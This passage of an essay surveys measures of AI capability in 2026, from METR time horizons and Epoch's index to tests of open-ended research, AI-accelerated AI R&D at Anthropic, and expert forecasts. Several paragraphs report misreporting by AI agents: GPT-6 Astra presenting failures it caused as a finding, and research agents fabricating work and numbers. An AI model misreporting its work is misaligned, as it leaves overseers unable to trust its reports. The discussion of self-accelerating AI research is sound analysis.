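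The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, while longer tasks became steadily more difficult. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so some of the fast growth between them probably came from the small difference in difficulty between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. That can't explain the growth in 2026, because the leading models' horizons were already well above 30 minutes.

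### Extrapolating to a working month

Suppose that the leading models had a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double

log₂(167 / 40) ≈ 2.06 times

At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 7.4 months, until early July 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the slower trend and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

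Plausible changes to the assumptions move the date a long way:

| Assumption | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 7 | July 2027 |
| True horizon is 2.3 times longer (92 hours) | 3 | February 2027 |
| True horizon is 2.3 times shorter (17 hours) | 12 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time returns to 207 days | 14 | January 2028 |
| 80 per cent success needed (8 hours now) | 16 | March 2028 |
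| 17 hours now, and doubling every 207 days | 22 | September 2028 |

Forecasts of this trend have a poor record even over a few months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, describes an earlier forecast that AI agents would still fail about half the time at 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. The post says this no longer seemed plausible after Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Another post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. The November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth per year.

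### The gap between METR's tasks and real work

Most jobs contain few tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions, need no background knowledge of the project and are scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, although they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

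The people METR timed were also new to each task. When METR had contractors fix problems in its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio applied generally, METR's 40-hour tasks would take someone already familiar with the work two to eight hours.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the factor is 33, a model with an estimated 80 per cent horizon of eight hours can manage real work tasks of only about 15 minutes.

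The difference between newcomers and insiders might account for much of this factor of 33, if the companies timed tasks by how long their own employees take. Some requests may also be impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses. But OpenAI reported, according to Newsroom America, that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. The models are therefore less useful at work than their time horizons suggest, though perhaps by much less than that factor.

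### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update included tasks that software can't score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing a good evaluation requires choosing an ability worth measuring, finding tasks that reveal it, and foreseeing how a system could do well without it. For example, one image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos.

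METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. They rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. A design can apparently meet this bar without being something METR's researchers would want to use.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This matters for reinforcement learning, where developers might use a model to judge attempts that no program can check. A model that can't reliably recognise a good argument would reward some bad ones.

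Two tasks are not much evidence, and staff from a single organisation judged the designs. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the new evaluations, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

### Epoch AI's index and its own office work

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its formula resembles METR's, but it estimates difficulty from the models' scores instead of from human times:

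expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A program fits these numbers for all models and benchmarks at once, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other results link them. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and an α of 0.1, a model with a capability of 165 should score 50 per cent, and one with 174 should score 71 per cent.

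The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, this makes the index harder to interpret than a time horizon, but it can cover many more kinds of test. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it soon afterwards.

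A single overall score also hides how much a model's ability varies by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points, two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. It scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

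Epoch AI tested models on its own work to see what such scores mean for an actual job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the evaluators held them to the standard they expect from employees. Each task had a rubric, a list of what a good result must include or get right. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the rubric on average.

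Some of the failures were errors of judgement that an experienced researcher would probably have avoided. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra limited their output length so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart, although it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow, while a human designer produced a simple one.

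Epoch AI repeated the test in November with the two new leaders of its index. According to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), neither they nor the other four models met the employee standard.

A model that meets 65 per cent of a rubric has not done 65 per cent of the job because, as Hong and colleagues point out, it may have met the easier requirements, and a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. Small faults also add up, so a model with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements meets all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

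EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a benchmark of 36 sales tasks, where most leading models scored 85 to 91 per cent on average but fully completed only about 30 per cent of the tasks. Rox, the company behind the benchmark, sells AI software for sales teams, so it has a commercial interest in how people see general-purpose models.

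Nearly complete work can therefore become acceptable quite suddenly. Epoch AI has already removed the task of making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step.

### Mental faculties, unfamiliar puzzles and paid projects

In *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested AI systems on ten broad faculties, including reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. The faculties were drawn from a theory of human ability that psychologists developed from decades of intelligence testing. Each faculty is worth 10 per cent of the total, and a system that matched a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100 per cent.

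GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total is a simple sum, so its strengths make up for that zero. A geometric mean would reduce the total to zero, and a compromise that penalises uneven abilities less harshly than the geometric mean gives about 24 per cent. These scores are more than a year old and surely understate current models' reasoning and vision. Memory has been harder to improve, and most deployed systems still don't learn lasting skills from their work.

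The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. People with no training could complete all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent at launch.

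That score depends on how efficiently a system wins, as well as whether it wins. For each level, the scoring rule divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI system used and squares the result, so a system that wins with ten times as many actions gets only 1 per cent. Launch scores go out of date quickly. On the previous version, leading models scored below 5 per cent in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent eleven months later. The March 2026 result shows that models then were very bad at exploring unfamiliar games, but it is weak evidence about the models of December.

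The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Human evaluators compared the agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded at 2.5 per cent of the projects, and GPT-5 at 1.7 per cent. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the failures and incomplete or malformed files in 35.7 per cent.

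Many of these projects depend on how something looks or sounds, which partly explains why the scores are so much lower than on METR's software tasks. The scores also predate all the models released in 2026. In June 2026, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported that agents still rarely met professional standards on another Scale AI benchmark.

### Moravec's paradox

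People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easy to draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at finding the cats until the 2010s. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning is easier to automate than perception and movement.

The paradox limits what any measure based on human time can show. Ord notes that AI systems struggle with some simple tasks in spatial reasoning and intuitive physics that people can do quickly, but can quickly do other work that would take people extremely long. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so AI systems could have a horizon of a week in software and minutes in another field.

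Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had longer to improve the older skills. Epoch AI considers this incomplete, because basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. It argues that natural selection put little pressure on communication for most of that time, since an animal gains little by communicating well when the rest of its species does it badly. A skill should be hard to automate if it is old and being better at it greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Plentiful training data can make up for some of the difficulty.

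From this account, Epoch AI predicted in 2025 which kinds of work AI would automate relatively early:

- **The abstract parts of mathematics and science.** This was right for mathematics, given the proofs of 2026. Planning and interpreting experiments has gone more slowly, as Epoch AI's own office test shows.
- **Software engineering.** This was largely right. By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months, though with flaws.
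- **Art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images.** This was partly right. AI systems produce all three in huge quantities, but they still fall short on much of the professional design work that clients pay for.
- **Large parts of senior management.** There is little evidence for this yet. Epoch AI expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, which is hard to measure.

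Epoch AI expected the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate, and so far it has. Driving fits this pattern less well, because it depends heavily on vision and quick reactions, yet Waymo's driverless taxis were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week by the end of 2025. Reaching that point took well over a decade of development on one narrow task.

The successful predictions only modestly support the evolutionary explanation. When Epoch AI made them, AI systems were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming, and both subjects have the advantage that software can check the results.

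Models are much worse at designing evaluations and planning research projects than at proving theorems. Evolution alone doesn't explain this gap, because all three skills are equally new in evolutionary terms. But the first two are harder to check, since no program can score them reliably. Ease of checking therefore seems to explain more of the unevenness within office work, while evolution better explains why a model that can prove a theorem can't yet control a robot well enough to fix a leaking pipe.

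## The dispute over how fast the gap is narrowing

People who expect AI systems to match human experts within a few years usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems are improving as fast as the measurements suggest.
2. The measurements reflect general ability, not just skill at tasks that are easy to check.
3. Progress will continue at this pace or speed up.
4. Once AI systems can do people's work, they will take it over.

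Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the four premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

### Whether the measured trends are real

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent a few months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

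Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that nobody has a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, as they do on a thermometer. Suppose a model's time horizon goes from one hour to two, four and then eight in successive years. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, because the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, but steady if measured in doublings. Neither scale is the correct one, so a claim that progress is "twice as fast" on one scale may not hold on another.

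Changing the scale doesn't change which model is better, though. Models from 2026 prove theorems and finish week-long software tasks that models from 2024 could not. The improvement is real and fast, but claims about how much it has accelerated are much less certain.

### Whether progress carries over to open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, but point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers.

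Kapoor's team tested an AI system on open-ended research by giving it the research questions from two unpublished papers and asking those papers' authors to judge what it wrote. A Nature article that Huxiu republished in Chinese as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes the results. The system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. It ran hundreds of experiments, wrote a decent review of earlier work and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not backtrack when its method failed, and left much of its time and computing unused. The original papers' authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

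Other tests found similar weaknesses. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write 15 papers that followed up on work by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had listed for a good paper, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

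Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method that matched one people had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement.

These results show that agents were bad at open-ended research in 2026, but they don't show that the gap is growing. Showing that would require giving the same open-ended test to successive models and comparing the trend with the trend on verifiable tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests but have only early results so far. Some experts also blame the software around the model in the first test and think tighter controls would have prevented some of the failures.

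Some evidence suggests that judgement is improving too. For example, METR rated newer models higher at designing evaluations. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, though they mostly fail to pick better questions. It also cites an analysis that found AI's "research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Lewis's objection applies strongly to this finding, because it isn't clear what twice as much taste would be.

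The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI may not need to be good at open-ended work in general to speed up AI research. Much of that research tries to improve a number, such as a benchmark score or a program's running time. AI systems could help improve those numbers, and researchers could then use the faster progress to fix the systems' weaknesses.

Owen and Bye's test counts against part of this reply, because their agents also had a number to improve and still found only a small part of what people had found. Coming up with a good idea can be hard even when checking it is easy. OpenAI's own figures are also uneven. Its agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex programming tasks related to running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

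### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use.

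METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR calculated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

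METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, each year now brings an extra year of progress at the old pace, and AI would account for about 0.8 of that extra year. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It also found that AI still needs human help to make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

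Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR acknowledges that criticising the redactions could lead to it losing access in future.

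Anthropic's earlier estimate was slightly lower: in August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

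#### A rival explanation

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), a pseudonymous blogger, offers a different explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

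This fits the public data well, including METR's lower figure for all developers combined. METR also thinks that factors other than AI influenced the start of Anthropic's acceleration. Its reasons for crediting AI with most of the present speed are redacted, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust its judgement.

The next year or so should help settle whether Anthropic's progress sped up because of a single improvement in training or because of help from AI. In the first case, progress would stay steady at the new rate, while in the second it should speed up again as the models get better.

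### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. She reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computation, and only the improvement in algorithms has sped up. Finding better algorithms also requires experiments, which need computation of their own.

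A simple version of this calculation is

overall speed-up = a × √L + (1 − a)

L is how many times faster researchers work, and a is the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms. The square root comes from assuming that labour and experiments matter equally, so doubling just one of them raises output by only about 41 per cent.

If a is 0.7, doubling the overall pace requires √L to be 2.43, so researchers would have to work about 5.9 times as fast. Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

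The same formula explains why estimates were much lower earlier in the year. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast, but progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. With L at 1.6 and a at 0.7, the formula gives 1.19.

The staff's own estimate may be unreliable. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, when the tools had actually made them 19 per cent slower. Models have improved enormously since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

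In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All had eight hours to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This is better evidence than a survey because the models were assigned at random. But it compares one AI system with another, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It also covers only one task, which a computer can score.

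### Pretraining loss

OpenAI published another sign of acceleration in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives measurements of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this the key to understanding progress in AI.

The measure is log-perplexity, or loss:

loss = −(average of ln p)

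Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The test text is code from OpenAI's own software that the models had not seen in training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing important results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 per cent.

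In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard formulas would predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss usually takes more resources than the last. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare evidence from inside a company that pretraining still produces gains.

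Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the new rate, which is based on less than a year of data, continues.

A sevenfold change in this slope doesn't mean that AI is becoming useful seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out.

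OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens in 2024. If it didn't correct for this, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later acceleration look greater. But the change came long before February 2026, so it can't explain why the loss started to fall so quickly then.

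### Algorithms and computation

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve also falls over time. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in abilities in recent years, and cited as evidence that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the best, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

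An outside estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in about two years and seven months, which is the central estimate for the number of operations a human brain performs in its first 32 years. The gap in computation could therefore close quite soon, though the gap in data might not.

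If algorithms matter this much, AI progress could speed up without new chips or power stations. But Kaplan also called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may also depend on larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10 per cent in a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. If computation stopped growing, such techniques would bring smaller gains. Davidson thinks this is probably a minor obstacle, because companies are likely to measure algorithmic progress every few months, and computation doesn't grow much in that time.

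### How compounding or diminishing returns change the date

Faster progress produces better AI systems, which can speed up progress further, but the remaining ideas also get harder to find. A small calculation shows how much the pace of progress depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose that matching human experts at all cognitive tasks would take eight more years at the pace before October 2025. (Nobody knows the real number.) Progress is now twice as fast, and its speed is multiplied by r every year. After n years, total progress is

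2 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

| Yearly change in speed (r) | Time to make eight years' progress | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles (2) | 2.25 years | early 2029 |
| Grows by half (1.5) | 2.7 years | August 2029 |
| Stays the same (1) | 4 years | end of 2030 |
| Falls by a fifth (0.8) | 7.2 years | early 2034 |
| Halves (0.5) | never | never |

The last case never reaches the target because the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4. If r is below 1, total progress can't exceed 2/(1 − r), so the target is out of reach whenever r is 0.75 or less. In practice, more computation would probably keep some progress going. All five cases start from the same speed in December 2026, so METR's measurement can't distinguish between them.

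Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this possibility seriously, partly because METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that AI could be close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027.

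Another calculation from 2026 shows that such extrapolations can fail badly. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that spring, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that if time horizons doubled every month from an estimated 87 hours, seven doublings would bring them to 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of the year. The post called this unlikely, and METR's figure for the time horizon in November was about one working week.

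Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI does more research work, more work produces more research overall, and more research produces better AI. The loop speeds up by itself only if an improvement in AI leads, after all three steps, to a larger one.

Davidson finds the first step much stronger than he had thought. The second also looks stronger, because progress doubled without faster growth in computation. This rules out some economists' view that a lack of computation would cancel out almost any increase in research labour, though the shortage could still become serious later. The third step looks slightly stronger. Davidson therefore now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner, but still thinks the loop could either speed up or slow down after that.

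This reading of the evidence seems right to me, except that its first step assumes METR is correct that AI caused most of the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, there is much less reason to expect r to be above 1.

### Whether ability turns into automation

Many businesses and workers still use AI little or not at all. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use it, though the share is more than 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

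Even these figures overstate automation, because most people who use AI at work are still doing the work.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations, more than AI's abilities, will set the pace of change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies find a safe way to shorten them. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous.

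Electric motors are a good precedent. American factories began to install them in the late nineteenth century, but at first many owners just put one large motor where the steam engine used to be. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and schools, but weak for AI companies. They can give a new model to their own researchers before anyone else has it, and they don't need a regulator's approval to let it write code. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to slow AI research directly, though it could reduce the revenue that pays for the research. AI could surpass human experts at many tasks years before most organisations rely on it to do those tasks.

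### Three forecasts

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion in AI abilities before 2029. In a 2025 essay, Erdil had argued that AI research needs both labour and computation for experiments, and that AI lacks many abilities that ordinary jobs require.

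Yann LeCun thinks current methods will stall. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model in three to five years. He argued that such models don't understand the physical world, have no lasting memory, and can't really reason or plan.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | At the end of 2028, agents still can't invent training methods as good as those of human researchers |
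| Erdil | Full automation around 2040 | AI progress keeps speeding up for several years, although computation for experiments grows no faster |
| LeCun | Language models of the present kind stall and give way to another design | A system trained by today's methods learns unfamiliar physical tasks about as easily as a person |

Patel and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest, because AI could match every expert by 2030 and still take another decade to replace people throughout the economy. They disagree mainly about whether AI research can keep accelerating without much more computation.

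Patel's forecast also assumes that other fields will follow mathematics, but most fields lack the proof checkers that mathematics has. The poor results on open-ended research make 2030 look early for every field except AI research, where many results are easy to measure.

The proofs of 2026 already count against LeCun's claim about reasoning. His points about memory and the physical world have held up better.
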